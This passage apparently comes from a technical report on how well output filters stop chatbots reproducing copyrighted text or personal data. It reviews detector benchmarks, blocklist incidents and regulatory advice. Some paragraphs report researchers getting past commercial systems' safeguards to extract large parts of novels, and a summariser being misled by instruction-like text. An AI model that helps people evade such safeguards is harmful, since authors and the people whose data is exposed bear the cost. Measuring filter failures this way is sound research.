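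MemFree did little better in a 2026 test on models newer and larger than GPT-Neo. *Anchored Decoding* compares several methods on Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 4, using excerpts from 16 copyrighted novels. It sets a target of closing at least 75% of the gap in copying between the tested model and a reference model trained on openly licensed text. Each of the three models was compared with two reference models, and MemFree reached the target in one of the six comparisons, with Llama 3.1. It fell short when Llama 3.1 was compared with the other reference model, so the result depends partly on how much accidental overlap is considered normal.

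MemFree did not slow the model down, but it affected what the model wrote. At the setting that reached the target, web searches supported 37% of the claims in the model's short biographies, compared with 53% under anchored decoding.

### What GitHub and Microsoft offer

Since June 2022, GitHub, a code-hosting company owned by Microsoft, has let Copilot users block suggestions that match public code. The limit for a match was 150 characters, not counting spaces. According to GitHub's *Preview*, blocking "doesn't address all use cases", and the company later developed an alternative that gives references to the matching code.

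Copilot now compares each suggestion and the code around it, about 150 characters in all, with an index of every public repository on GitHub. The index covers billions of files, and GitHub allows 10 to 20 milliseconds for a lookup. GitHub reports that fewer than 1% of suggestions match. Depending on the user's settings, Copilot either discards a matching suggestion or keeps it and adds a reference with the matching file's address and, if GitHub found one, its licence.

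When Copilot adds a reference to its output, the programmer still has to decide what to do with the code. To check that the feature works, GitHub suggests having Copilot write FizzBuzz, a beginner's exercise in which a program counts upwards and replaces some numbers with words. One sample log lists two sources for the result. One has no identified licence, and the other is under GPL-3.0, which requires people who distribute software built on the code to release their source code on the same terms. A programmer cannot tell from the log which file, if either, the model learned from, or whether such a common exercise is original enough for copyright to protect it.

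Copilot's matching also has gaps. GitHub refreshes the index only every few months and leaves out private repositories and code hosted elsewhere. In the editor, Copilot provides references only for suggestions that the programmer accepts, and it does not check suggestions that the programmer has altered. Copilot's coding agent, which writes code in the background without supervision, does not apply the option to block matches, according to GitHub's *Copilot coding agent supports code referencing* (2026). Even when a company's policy is set to "Block", the agent adds matching code to the project and highlights it in its logs, so a company that relies on that setting for compliance has to read the logs.

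Microsoft's protected-material detector for ordinary text became generally available in September 2024. It returns only true or false, and Shao (2024), in *GA release of Protected Material Detection in Azure AI Content Safety*, says that "true" means the text is a copyright violation. But Microsoft's detailed rules cover only four categories: song lyrics, news, recipes and selected web content (currently the health site WebMD). Novels are not listed, so a chapter of *Harry Potter* falls outside the detector's stated scope.

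Within the four categories, the rules follow copyright law more closely than simple text matching would. They allow a list of ingredients, for example, but not 40 characters of somebody's anecdote about the dish. For news, the rules also cover text that is "substantially similar" to a passage of more than 200 characters. Exact matching cannot detect all such text, which may be why Microsoft elsewhere lists the detector among its classifiers.

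The detector also affects a customer's contract with Microsoft, because the Customer Copyright Commitment may not cover text that is flagged late in the faster streaming mode. The commitment determines who pays to defend against a copyright claim, but it does not make a copied verse lawful, and the songwriter is not a party to it.

### How long a match has to be

With a short window, a filter catches more copies but also blocks more common phrases. Ippolito and colleagues chose ten tokens, or about seven words, and called this very conservative. Their filter contained "The quick brown fox jumped over the lazy dog" and the name of an American law, the Congressional Budget and Impoundment Control Act of 1974. MemFree would block the last token of that name, the year, so the model would probably write the wrong year.

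The same setting can also be stricter in one language than in another. GPT-Neo's vocabulary suits English and splits Russian words into many more tokens, so ten tokens of Russian contain much less text. In a test set that exists in both languages, the filter contained 5% of the ten-token runs in the English texts and 43% of those in the Russian ones. A matching filter can therefore treat speakers of different languages unequally, even though it doesn't interpret language. Measuring runs in words or characters instead of tokens would reduce the problem.

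A filter with a long window doesn't flag common phrases, but it misses short copies. The table gives the shortest match that counts under various filters and research methods, with approximate lengths in words.

| Filter or method | Shortest match |
|---|---|
| Coverage measure in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* | 5 words |
| MemFree, as first tested | 10 tokens (7 words) |
| Microsoft, prose in recipes | 40 characters (7 words) |
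| Microsoft, song lyrics | 12 words |
| GitHub Copilot | about 150 characters of code |
| Microsoft, news | just over 200 characters (35 words) |
| Usual research standard for memorisation | 50 tokens (37 words) |
| *Extracting books from production language models* | 100 words |

*Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) reported that commercial models, after further training on novels, could reproduce as much as 85% to 90% of a book that was not part of that training. Cooper considers this figure invalid, largely because the experiment counted any run of five or more words that appeared anywhere in the book. The models generated about 100 times as much text as the book itself. A phrase such as "two cups on the table" would count each time the novel used it, even if the model had never seen the novel. The prompts also contained detailed summaries of the passages, which may have given away some of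 the wording. Cooper accepts that the paper also found genuine copying, including some passages hundreds of words long.

A five-word minimum might still suit a cautious filter, since an operator may prefer blocking too much to blocking too little. But it is a poor basis for claims about what a model has memorised, or for telling a court how much of a book a chatbot can supply.

### Whole novels from commercial systems

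*Extracting books from production language models*, published in January 2026, tested four commercial systems: Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 3. The researchers asked each one to continue novels from their opening lines and then kept asking for more. Eleven of the books were in copyright in the United States.

The researchers measured near-verbatim recall, the share of a book that a system reproduced in long, nearly exact passages. A program finds the runs of words that the output and the book have in common, in the same order. It joins runs separated by no more than two words, then discards any shorter than 20 words. It repeats this with gaps of up to ten words and a minimum of 100 words. Finally, it divides the number of matching words that remain by the length of the book. Suppose a system reproduces 90 words exactly, produces a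 page of different text, and then reproduces 400 words with an occasional change. Only the second passage counts, without the changed words. The measure misses some real copying but is very unlikely to count coincidental matches.

Gemini reproduced 76.8% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* at a cost of $2.44, and its longest passage was 9,070 words. Grok reproduced 70.3% at a cost of $8.16, and its longest passage was 6,337 words. The researchers needed no trick to make either system start copying. However, they chose the settings that produced the most text, and Gemini's settings also kept a copyright safeguard from interrupting, so the test did not quite match everyday use. They also got past the safeguards of the other two systems, obtaining nearly all of two copyrighted novels from one and much less from the other.

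Most experiments yielded 10% of a book or less, but a small share of a long book can still be a lot of text. The 1.3% of *A Game of Thrones* that Grok reproduced came to about 3,700 words. As a control, the researchers tried a novel published in July 2025, too late to be in the training data, and none of the systems could continue it.

The results show that these systems as a whole let long copied passages through, but outsiders cannot tell which safeguard failed. In early runs, Gemini sometimes returned an empty answer with a link to documentation on reciting copyrighted material, which suggests that a filter blocked the output. After 23 requests, Grok gave a written refusal to continue *1984*, which could have come from the model or a filter. GPT-4.1 sometimes refused a request and later complied with an identical one.

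The failures are also weak evidence that matching doesn't work. A passage of several thousand words copied almost exactly almost certainly contains many matching runs long enough for any of the filters in the table to detect. A matching filter with the novel in its index would have found them, so the likelier explanations are that the system had no such filter, that the book was missing from its index, or that the filter didn't always act on the matches it found. An operator can fix all three problems without a better method of comparison.

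The researchers ran their experiments in August and September 2025 and informed the four companies. In December the procedure still worked on some of the systems. All four models are now well behind the best available. The figures do not apply to current systems, whose makers may have changed the model, the filter or both.

### Trained detectors of near-copies

A classifier can learn to recognise copying that exact matching misses. In *ISACL*, Zhang, Su and colleagues (2025) try to do this before the model writes anything. As a language model reads a prompt, it computes internal states, which are long lists of numbers that encode what it has read. ISACL is a small neural network that uses these states to predict whether the model is about to copy. One version also receives a matching passage from a database of protected books.

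To train it, the researchers gave open models excerpts from novels and compared each continuation with the original text using ROUGE-L, a score based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, with gaps allowed. They labelled the highest-scoring continuations as leaks and the lowest-scoring as harmless, and discarded the rest. The table shows the accuracy of the version with the database as they kept more of the excerpts.

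| Excerpts kept | Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | Mistral v0.1, 7 billion | Llama 3.1, 70 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top and bottom 10% | 92.4% | 99.0% | 100% |
| Top and bottom 20% | 83.3% | 83.3% | 95.1% |
| Top and bottom 30% | 77.1% | 78.0% | 94.5% |

Accuracy fell as harder cases were included, and even the last row leaves out the middle 40% of excerpts, where a filter would have the most trouble. Accuracy also varied with the wording of the prompt, ranging from 70% to 87% across three other prompts with the largest model and the top and bottom 30%. The researchers split the excerpts between training and testing at random, so passages from the same novel could be in both sets. The classifier may partly have learned to recognise familiar novels, which is easier than predicting that the model will copy them.

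In ordinary traffic, copying is also far rarer than in this test. At the rate that Aerni and colleagues found, a million answers contain about 100 long copies. A detector that was right 95% of the time on both copied and uncopied answers would catch about 95 of those copies and wrongly flag about 50,000 other answers. It could still be useful as a first check, followed by a slower comparison of flagged answers with the original text. ISACL is fast enough for this. With the largest model, it took 0.14 seconds, while writing the continuation and comparing it took 1.68 seconds. But ISACL needs the model's internal states, which companies that rent a model usually cannot see.

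ISACL's labels come from a similarity score, so the classifier can at best learn to predict that score. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that practical use will require more precise criteria, particularly for paraphrases and similar ideas.

### Why a match does not settle infringement

American courts can find infringement without an exact copy. The test is substantial similarity, which federal appeals courts apply differently, as Lemley and Cooper (2026) explain in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*. The Ninth Circuit, which covers California, combines an objective comparison with the response of an ordinary observer. The Second Circuit, which covers New York, has asked whether the defendant took too much of what pleases lay listeners. Neither test specifies how many words must match. Fair use is a separate question, so even a substantially similar text can be lawful.

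A few variations on the retirement speech show how much the answers to the two questions can differ. The table assumes that the filter looks for exact runs of 12 words and has all the works in its index. The last column is only a rough guide, since courts decide each case on its facts.

| Passage in the speech | Does the filter flag it? | Is it likely to infringe? |
|---|---|---|
| The pop song's verse, copied without permission | Yes | Yes |
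| The same verse, under a licence that covers this use | Yes | No |
| A verse from an 18th-century hymn | Yes | No |
| Two lines of the song, quoted to comment on them | Yes, if long enough | Often not |
| A parody that keeps much of the wording | Perhaps | Depends on the parody and the country |
| The verse with a few words changed | Perhaps not | Yes |
| A new scene with characters from a recent novel | No | Possibly |

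An operator can correct some of the false alarms by marking the songs it has licensed in the index and removing works that are out of copyright. But copyright expires at different times in different countries. George Orwell's *1984* left copyright in Britain at the end of 2020, 70 years after his death, but remains protected in the United States. A service with users in both countries would need two indexes or have to apply the stricter rule to everyone.

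Quotation and parody are harder to judge, because whether they are lawful depends on the purpose of the copy and the text around it. A guard model could consider both, but it would bring back the errors of trained classifiers that matching was meant to avoid. MemFree, like unlearning, may even turn a lawful quotation into a legally doubtful imitation by changing a word or two and leaving the rest.

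A filter that compares wording cannot catch the case in the last row of the table. Researchers who tested the four commercial systems noticed that even output that did not count as copied often repeated a book's characters, plot and themes, though they did not measure how often. Copyright can protect these elements as well as the wording.

### What test would settle the question

Existing studies measure either a filter in the laboratory or a whole commercial system from outside. To learn whether its filter prevents infringement, a company would have to test the filter on its own model's answers. It could collect a million ordinary answers while the filter records its decisions without blocking anything, but only about 100 of them would contain a long exact copy.

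To find the near-copies as well, the company would need a looser search that tolerates changed words and covers a much larger library than the filter's own index. Copyright lawyers who did not know the filter's decisions would judge every passage that the search found or the filter flagged, plus a random sample of the rest. They would need to know about licences. Several lawyers should judge each passage, because they would sometimes disagree. The results would give the filter's recall for infringing text and the share of its flags that were real infringements.

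A second round should use direct requests for well-known works, because ordinary traffic contains few such requests. Running it with the filter on and off would separate the filter's effect from the model's own refusals. The requests should also cover books published after the model's training data ends, as in the book study, to measure how many matches arise by chance. Cooper also asks researchers to report what their experiments cost, because a copy that costs thousands of dollars to obtain is a different threat from one that takes a single request.

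The reasons for the misses would matter as much as their number. If most of the missed passages came from works outside the index, the company could add those works. If most were near-copies, it would need another kind of detector or a change to the model. If the lawyers called most of the flagged passages lawful, the filter would be withholding text that users have a right to receive. None of this would show whether people use the chatbot instead of buying the book, which Cooper treats as a question that needs its own evidence.

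Outsiders cannot run this test because they cannot switch off the filter or search its index. GitHub's and Microsoft's descriptions of their filters give the minimum length of a match, but not the recall or false positive rate.

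## Can a filter protect personal data?

An operator can store a song to find copies of it, but no operator has a list of every private fact that a language model might output. Filters for personal data therefore use general detectors, which look for anything that has the form of personal data, whoever it concerns, or blocklists, which contain the names of particular people, usually people who have complained.

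General detectors catch nearly all email addresses and most names, but they miss many home addresses and remove a lot of harmless text. Blocklists find exact names reliably but also block lawful text about everyone who shares a listed name. Neither method can detect whether a statement about a person is true.

### How the two designs work

General detectors in commercial use often combine several techniques, according to *Safer Reasoning Traces* (2026). For data with a fixed format, they search for patterns. Sixteen digits in groups of four, for example, may be a payment card number. A checksum then rules out most numbers that fit the pattern by chance. For cards, the program doubles every second digit, starting with the second from the right, subtracts 9 from any result above 9, and adds the results to the remaining digits. The total must be a multiple of 10. The number 4111 1111 1111 1111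 gives 30, so it passes. One random number in ten also passes, so some detectors look for nearby words such as "card" or "payment" as well.

Names and street addresses have no checksum, so detectors find them by named entity recognition, in which a trained model labels every token of the text. *Model Card for OpenAI Privacy Filter* (de Bourcy, Ghalebikesabi et al., 2026) describes a free detector with eight categories, including private names, addresses and phone numbers. Each category has four labels, for tokens that begin an item, continue it, end it or are the whole of it. One more label marks ordinary text, which makes 33 in total. In "14 Alder Lane", the model should label "14" as the beginning of an address, "Alder" as its continuation and "Lane" as its end. A second step then chooses the most plausible sequence of labels, ruling out sequences in which an address ends before it begins.

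The filter can mask the personal data it finds or pseudonymise it, which means replacing each name with a consistent stand-in such as NAME-1. The reader can then still tell when two sentences concern the same person.

A blocklist needs no training, since it is a matching filter with names in its index.

### One paragraph through both filters

Suppose a retired harp teacher, Marta Lindqvist, has asked a company to erase her data. Its chatbot then writes this item for a school newsletter:

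> Marta Lindqvist taught the harp at Norrby School for thirty years. Her former pupil May Garnet now leads the choir, which will open its concert with Mozart. Mrs Lindqvist lives at 14 Alder Lane. The school's first harp teacher is still recovering from a stroke. The order number for the sheet music is 4111 1111 1111 1111.

The results in the table are invented, but tests of real detectors have found similar mistakes.

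| Words in the item | General detector | Blocklist with "Marta Lindqvist" |
|---|---|---|
| Marta Lindqvist | Masks the name | Finds the name |
| Mrs Lindqvist | Masks the name | Misses it, because the first name is absent |
| 14 Alder Lane | May mask it | Misses it |
| The first harp teacher's stroke | Misses it | Misses it |
| May Garnet | Misses it, taking the words for a month and a mineral | Correctly ignores it |
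| Mozart | Wrongly masks it | Correctly ignores it |
| The order number | Wrongly masks it as a card number | Correctly ignores it |

Both filters let through the most sensitive fact, which is about Lindqvist's health and identifies her even without her name. The company could add her surname alone to its blocklist, but the filter would then flag everyone named Lindqvist. If a match blocks the whole answer, the school won't get its concert notice either.

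### What current detectors catch

Recall depends heavily on the type of data. Hsu and Berlin (2026), in *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels*, compared a detector they built at Cisco with three others. They set each threshold so that the detector wrongly reported a given type of data in at most 0.1% of 100,000 real chatbot conversations. They measured recall on a test set in eight languages. A dash means they could not make a fair comparison.

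| Type of data | Cisco | NVIDIA GLiNER | Fastino GLiNER2 | OpenAI Privacy Filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email address | 99.9% | 98.3% | 98.2% | 99.0% |
| Phone number | 90.4% | 80.8% | 93.5% | 94.8% |
| Payment card number | 97.6% | 68.5% | 56.8% | – |
| Social security number | 92.3% | 49.4% | – | – |
| Tax number | 85.4% | 63.7% | 39.5% | – |

The Cisco detector covers 12 types of data but not names or street addresses. At a false positive rate of 0.1% for each type, a million answers without personal data could produce up to 12,000 false alarms.

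These figures also depend on who labelled the test data. In the original labels, "Don't forget to bring your YV9022888!" was marked as containing a passport number, although the sentence doesn't mention a passport. Hsu and Berlin had a language model relabel the data under stricter definitions. The same outputs from their detector have a recall for social security numbers of 92% with the new labels and 24% with the original ones. Two other language models judged a sample of the disputed labels and agreed with the new ones about 70% of the time.

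Home addresses are much harder for a filter to find than email addresses. OpenAI tested Privacy Filter on short English texts that contained personal data, with or without a phrase identifying the type of data. The table shows its recall.

| Type of data | No clue | Clue before the data | Clue after the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email address | 96.2% | 100% | 97.4% |
| Name | 88.5% | 99.4% | 95.5% |
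| Phone number | 31.8% | 91.9% | 57.4% |
| Address | 21.4% | 41.4% | 36.8% |

The detector missed more than half of the addresses, even when a clue came before them. The same model found 98% of all personal-data tokens on a large public benchmark, so a high overall score can hide a serious weakness in detecting one type of data.

#### The same detector on different kinds of text

In *OpenAI Privacy Filter*, Uppala (2026) tested several detectors on synthetic English texts from different fields. A detection counted only if it matched the labelled words exactly.

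| Text | Privacy Filter: precision | Privacy Filter: recall | Privacy Filter: F1 | Presidio: F1 | GPT-4o: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 86% | 85% | 0.86 | 0.43 | 0.54 |
| Customer support | 46% | 84% | 0.60 | 0.43 | 0.42 |
| Finance | 64% | 49% | 0.55 | 0.39 | 0.58 |
| Medical questions | 32% | 82% | 0.46 | 0.27 | 0.70 |
| Legal questions | 31% | 81% | 0.45 | 0.29 | 0.59 |

Presidio is a free toolkit, originally from Microsoft, that combines patterns with named entity recognition. Privacy Filter beat it in every row, but about two in three of Privacy Filter's flags on medical and legal questions were wrong. This is partly because the test counts only information about the person asking, so correctly recognising somebody else's name counts as a mistake. When OpenAI trained the model further on a tenth of the test's training examples, its token-level F1 score rose from 0.55 to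 0.96. A company with a clear rule and its own labelled examples can therefore get much better results by training the model further.

Presidio's published results vary too much for a single figure to describe its accuracy. In *Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models* (2026), it found every email address without a false alarm, but wrongly masked other text as names and web addresses. In *PIIBench* (2026), which merges several datasets, its F1 score for email was 0.13 and it caught none of 23 card numbers. *Utility-Preserving De-Identification for Math Tutoring* (2026) reports a recall of 75% but a precision of only 25% on maths lessons, because Presidio mistook ordinary numbers for personal data. In *Mind the Gap* (2026), its precision was nearly the same on familiar and unfamiliar text, but its recall fell from 89% to 78%.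 An operator who checked only the flagged texts would not notice such a fall.

Pattern-based tools do worst on the data the law protects most strictly. *REDACT* (Vats, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) tested five detectors on 1,000 synthetic records in 25 languages. Its most sensitive group of items includes health, religion, criminal offences and dates of birth. Presidio, a pattern-based tool, caught 7% of these items, while Privacy Filter caught 57%, GPT-4.1 74% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 77%. Presidio also caught only 2% of partial mentions, such as initials with a surname, while the two language models caught 78% and 84%.

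Detectors also work less well in some languages than in others. The Cisco detector's recall on card, social security and tax numbers was at least 96.9% in six European languages but about 65% in Hindi and Telugu. IBM says its guardrails detect harmful content only in English. In OpenAI's own tests on 13 other languages, Privacy Filter's recall ranged from 80% in Hausa to 93% in Portuguese. Uppala found much lower scores for names in general text, with an F1 of 0.40 in English, 0.04 in Persian and 0.03 in Ukrainian. Such text is a poor match for a detector of private information, which may explain the low English score but not the gap between the languages.

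#### Real documents

Most of these tests use synthetic text, but *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit* (Walia, Nudell and Chohlas-Wood, 2026) used 1,067 real police reports. California requires prosecutors to make an initial charging decision without seeing names or mentions of race, and the researchers had built a redaction tool, bc2, for this purpose. The table shows how many reports still contained at least one name after redaction.

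| Tool | Reports with a missed name |
|---|---|
| Presidio | 71.3% |
| OpenAI Privacy Filter | 66.6% |
| OpenAI GABRIEL, using GPT-5.4 | 22.8% |
| bc2, first version | 11.1% |
| bc2, current version | 2.1% |

The researchers improved bc2 on the same reports they used to test it, so 2.1% is probably too low. A language model checked the redacted reports, and the researchers corrected its counts using a human-labelled sample.

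The results for Presidio and Privacy Filter look worse than their recall because a report fails if even one item is missed. If a detector has a 98% chance of catching each name and its errors are independent, it will catch every name in a text with 50 names only 36% of the time. For a chatbot's answer with two names, it would catch both 96% of the time, but the remaining 4% could still expose many names because a chatbot may give millions of answers.

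### Whose names the detectors miss

In *Behind the Mask*, Mansfield, Paullada and Howell (2022) placed names in 32 sentences from customer service conversations and ran them through Amazon's and Google's cloud services and Presidio. The table gives the share of names each system missed. The researchers matched the groups of loan applicants so that rare names would not distort the comparison.

| Names | Amazon | Google | Presidio |
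|---|---|---|---|
| Loan applicants, Asian and Pacific Islander first names | 38.2% | 51.2% | 29.2% |
| Loan applicants, white first names | 25.3% | 18.6% | 25.8% |
| New York children, Black first names | 28.9% | 56.3% | 32.6% |
| New York children, white first names | 26.9% | 29.2% | 25.9% |
| Members of Congress, Asian and Pacific Islander full names | 23.0% | 12.1% | 11.7% |
| Members of Congress, Black full names | 15.2% | 9.7% | 9.5% |
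| Members of Congress, white and other full names | 12.1% | 6.7% | 7.7% |

Google's service missed Asian and Pacific Islander loan applicants nearly three times as often as white ones. Presidio's difference between those two groups was not statistically significant. All three tools missed fewer names when given full names, but gaps remained. But among the New York children, Amazon and Presidio missed fewer Asian than white names. *In the Name of Fairness* (2023) found a similar problem in tools that remove names from medical records. The gaps by race and by how common a name was were larger than those by gender.

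The 2022 figures are a poor guide to today's versions of these services, but newer language models also recognise some people's names less reliably than others. Pham, Kairouz and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Really Recognize Your Name?*, collected about 12,000 real names that differ by one letter from the name of a place, organisation, disease, mineral or bacterium. They put these names in deliberately ambiguous short texts, where each could refer to a person or a thing. GPT-5 recognised 72% of them, compared with 97% of popular American first names. PrivateAI, a commercial detector, recognised 72% and nearly 100% respectively. Human volunteers recognised only about two-thirds of a particularly difficult selection. Because the test used unusually difficult names and texts, the average customer's risk of being missed is lower than these results suggest, but someone with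 one of these names faces that risk repeatedly.

The same study tested parts of Clio, Anthropic's system for summarising how people use Claude without revealing who they are. The summaries included about 4% of the ambiguous names, rising to 18% when the conversation contained harmless text that resembled an instruction. A language model used as a filter can mistake the text it is checking for instructions.

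### The names that ChatGPT could not write

A blocklist avoids most of these recognition problems, but it can disrupt other people's conversations, as it did for ChatGPT users in late 2024. *ChatGPT refuses to say one specific name* (Cuthbertson, 2024) reported that ChatGPT displayed "I'm unable to produce a response" and ended the chat if a user asked for the name "David Mayer". 404 Media found that the names of two American law professors, Jonathan Turley and Jonathan Zittrain, had the same effect anywhere in a conversation. Zittrain compared the message to Windows' "blue screen of death" (Berkman Klein Center, 2024).

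OpenAI said one of its tools had flagged "David Mayer" by mistake, and the block on that name soon disappeared. The company had a clearer reason for blocking Brian Hood, an Australian mayor who threatened to sue for defamation in 2023 over false statements by ChatGPT. According to TechSpot, OpenAI agreed to filter out the statements and did so with a fixed block on Hood's name. ChatGPT had also invented a sexual harassment scandal about Turley and cited a made-up newspaper article as evidence. Turley said he had never threatened to sue and OpenAI had never contacted him.

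Nobody outside OpenAI knew which David Mayer the filter was meant to protect, if any. Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT's Banned Names* suggested a theatre historian whom terrorist watch lists had confused with a militant using the same name. Others suspected the environmentalist David Mayer de Rothschild, but ZME Science reported that he denied asking for his name to be removed.

ChatGPT's block on the name David Mayer affected everyone with that name equally. An article in the AI Incident Database (2024) estimates that hundreds or thousands of people may share it. The article gives the example of a teacher who could not have used ChatGPT to sort a class list because one pupil was called David Mayer. If one person with the name had a valid complaint, the filter would have protected that person by making the service less useful to all the others.

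### False statements and the noyb complaints

Blocking a person's name is a crude way to correct a false statement about them, but OpenAI has said it had no precise way to do so. In April 2024 noyb, a privacy organisation founded by the Austrian lawyer Max Schrems, complained to the Austrian regulator that ChatGPT gave a wrong date of birth for an unnamed public figure. Schrems told Fortune (2024) that he was that figure. According to heise online's *ChatGPT turns man into murderer*, OpenAI had replied that it could not correct the date but could block certain prompts. A general detector could mask the wrong date, but it would mask the right one too. A block on Schrems's name would also suppress accurate information about his public work.

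In March 2025 noyb filed a second complaint, this time in Norway, after Arve Hjalmar Holmen asked ChatGPT who he was. BBC's *Man files complaint after ChatGPT said he killed his children* quotes the answer, which falsely said that his two young sons had been found dead in a pond near the family home, and that he had murdered them and tried to kill a third child. The answer also included some accurate personal information, since the age gap between the sons roughly matched that of his real ones.

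OpenAI said the answer came from an earlier version of ChatGPT. ChatGPT stopped identifying Holmen as a murderer after an update let it search the web, but noyb maintained that the false information was still in the system (Dawn, 2025).

Both complaints were still pending when noyb last updated its public case records, in late 2025 for Schrems (*C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*) and in January 2026 for Holmen. The Austrian regulator decided that the Schrems case was not its responsibility alone, and in January 2025 Ireland's regulator passed it to a complaint-handling unit. The Irish regulator also took the lead in Holmen's case.

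### Why finding personal data does not settle the matter

Holmen's case shows why masking is a poor remedy for false statements. If a user asks about him by name and the filter replaces his name in the answer with NAME-1, the user still knows whom the murder story is about. A false accusation may also contain no phone number, address or other private fact to mask.

A filter can also make the opposite mistake and remove public information about public figures, such as the address of an official residence, which newspapers routinely print. OpenAI has trained an internal version of Privacy Filter to distinguish private from public addresses. The released version is also meant to leave public information alone, but de Bourcy and colleagues warn that it may remove the names of public entities when the context is unclear. They describe the model as an aid and say it should not be used to guarantee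 compliance or determine what is legal.

Nor does the text show whether someone has consented, so the operator needs a separate record of what each person has agreed to.

Finally, a text can identify someone without naming them, so a filter that catches every name can still miss personal data. Mansfield and colleagues recall how a researcher found the medical records of William Weld, a governor of Massachusetts, in a dataset without names by matching other details with outside information. Walia and colleagues measured a related problem, how well a program could predict from police reports whether the person arrested was non-white. With complete reports, the predictions had an AUC of 0.82 when comparing cases within a county, where 0.5 is chance. Removing names, mentions of race and descriptions of skin colour, as California requires prosecutors to do, lowered the score to 0.70. Also removing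 locations and more physical descriptions lowered it to 0.63.

### What a filter can reveal

A blocklist can reveal the fact its operator wants to protect. When ChatGPT gave the same unusual error for a handful of names, users worked out which names were on the list and speculated about why.

The risk of revealing who is on a blocklist depends on how distinctive the block is. As an invented example, suppose one named person in 10,000 is on the list and the filter always blocks listed names. If the block produces an error that never occurs for any other reason, a single error shows that the name is on the list. If the service instead gives an ordinary refusal, which 2% of unlisted names also trigger, only about one refused name in 200 is on the list. A vague notice therefore protects people on the list better than a special message, but it tells users less about why the service refused them.

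A filter built from the training data creates a similar risk. If it blocks only passages that were in the training data, a block confirms that the passage was there. Working out whether someone's data were used in training is called membership inference. A general detector that treats all private names alike reveals much less, because its response doesn't depend on who has complained.

### The French regulator's technical advice

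France's data protection regulator, the CNIL, recommends general rules over lists partly to deal with this problem. CNIL's *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects' rights* (2026), published in January, treats filtering as an alternative when retraining is disproportionate. It asks operators to try these measures in order:

1. Use general rules that detect personal data in the output and pseudonymise them, for example with named entity recognition, where producing personal data is not the purpose of the system.
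2. If that is not possible, use a blocklist, keep it secure and assess its effect on the outputs. The assessment should include how much the list increases the risk of membership inference and so helps outsiders identify people who have objected.

In either case, the operator must show that the filter is effective and that users cannot get around it. The CNIL also wants model suppliers to give the companies that deploy their models the means to apply these measures.

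General rules, such as replacing every name, suit a chatbot that helps customers with their washing machines, since it rarely needs to name anyone. They suit a general-purpose chatbot less well, because users ask it about politicians, authors and historical figures, and many answers would be useless without their names. The operator then has to either keep a list of names or distinguish private people from public ones, which brings back the errors of trained detectors.

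### What would show that a filter is adequate

As with copied text, the operator has to test the filter on its own model's answers. People should mark every item of personal data in those answers, including facts that identify someone indirectly. The operator should then report recall and precision for each type of data and each language, and compare results across groups of names. It should also report how many answers still contain at least one item that the filter should have removed.

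Testing a filter for personal data requires large samples. To show with 95% confidence that the filter misses fewer than 1% of home addresses, an operator would need to test about 300 randomly chosen addresses without a single miss. The same assurance in each of ten languages would require about 3,000. If the test combined all types of personal data, email addresses alone could make up that number, and the operator would learn almost nothing about how often the filter misses home addresses.

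An operator that uses a blocklist should also test it on answers about other people who share a listed name, on spelling variations, and on answers that refer to a listed person without naming them. To measure what the list reveals, the operator could have testers compare answers about listed people with answers about similar unlisted people. If the testers can tell the two groups apart much more often than chance, the list is revealing who objected.

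When someone complains about a false statement, the operator needs to check whether the system still makes the claim in any wording. The CNIL recommends that developers query a model with prepared prompts to find out what it has retained about a person. Running those prompts with the filter on and off would show whether the model has been corrected or the filter is only blocking its false answers. For Holmen, the test would have to check for the murder story as well as his name, because an answer that omits his name could still contain the story.

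## How reliable are the scores, and how well are they tested?

In the earlier example of 1,000 past answers, 20 broke the law and about one flag in four was correct. In ordinary traffic, violations may be much rarer. Suppose a chatbot gives 10 million answers and one in 10,000 breaks the law. That makes 1,000 violations and 9,999,000 lawful answers. In the table, every filter has a recall of 95%, and when several filters are used, their errors are independent.

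| Arrangement | Violations caught | Violations missed | Lawful answers flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One filter, 1% false positive rate | 950 | 50 | 99,990 | 0.94% |
| One filter, 0.1% false positive rate | 950 | 50 | 9,999 | 8.7% |
| Five filters for five different laws, 1% each | about 950 | about 50 | about 490,000 | 0.2% |
| Two filters for the same law, 1% each, both must flag | about 902 | about 98 | about 1,000 | 47% |
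| Three filters for the same law, 1% each, two must flag | about 993 | about 7 | about 2,980 | 25% |

With a single filter that has a 1% false positive rate, only one in 106 flagged outputs is a violation. Better recall hardly helps, since catching all 1,000 violations would raise precision only to 0.99%. Cutting the false positive rate to 0.1% would raise precision about ninefold.

The third row is for a company that uses five filters, one for each law it is concerned about, each of which wrongly flags 1% of lawful answers. If the filters' errors are independent, a lawful answer passes all five with a probability of 0.99^5, or 95.1%, so together they flag 4.9% of lawful answers. If the filters tend to wrongly flag the same answers, the total is smaller, though never below 1%.

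The improvement in the last two rows depends on the filters making independent errors, but language models tend to repeat each other's mistakes. If the second filter repeated half of the first one's false alarms, the pair would flag about 50,000 lawful answers instead of 1,000, and precision would fall from 47% to under 2%.

Some developers try to make the errors more independent. In *Nürnberg NLP @ GermEval Shared Task 2026*, Steigerwald, Rudolph and Albrecht (2026) had nine fine-tuned models vote on each text. They combined different base models and training methods, and preferred models whose scores rose and fell on different parts of the data. The system came first in all four tasks of a German competition on harmful tweets. The ranking is good evidence for voting, but it does not measure how independent the errors were.

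### When to act on a score

The best threshold follows from the costs of the two errors. Let p be the probability that an answer breaks the law, F the cost of flagging a lawful answer and M the cost of missing a violation. Flagging the answer costs (1 − p) × F on average, and letting it pass costs p × M. The filter should therefore act when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F, which is the same as:

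p > F / (F + M)

If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the filter should act on any answer with more than a 1% chance of being a violation. If a miss is 999 times as bad, the threshold is 0.1%. The single filter in the first row raises about 105 false alarms for every violation it catches, so it is worth running only if a miss is more than 105 times as bad as a false alarm. That may well be true for a leaked home address, but it may not be for a lyric quotation that runs one line too long.

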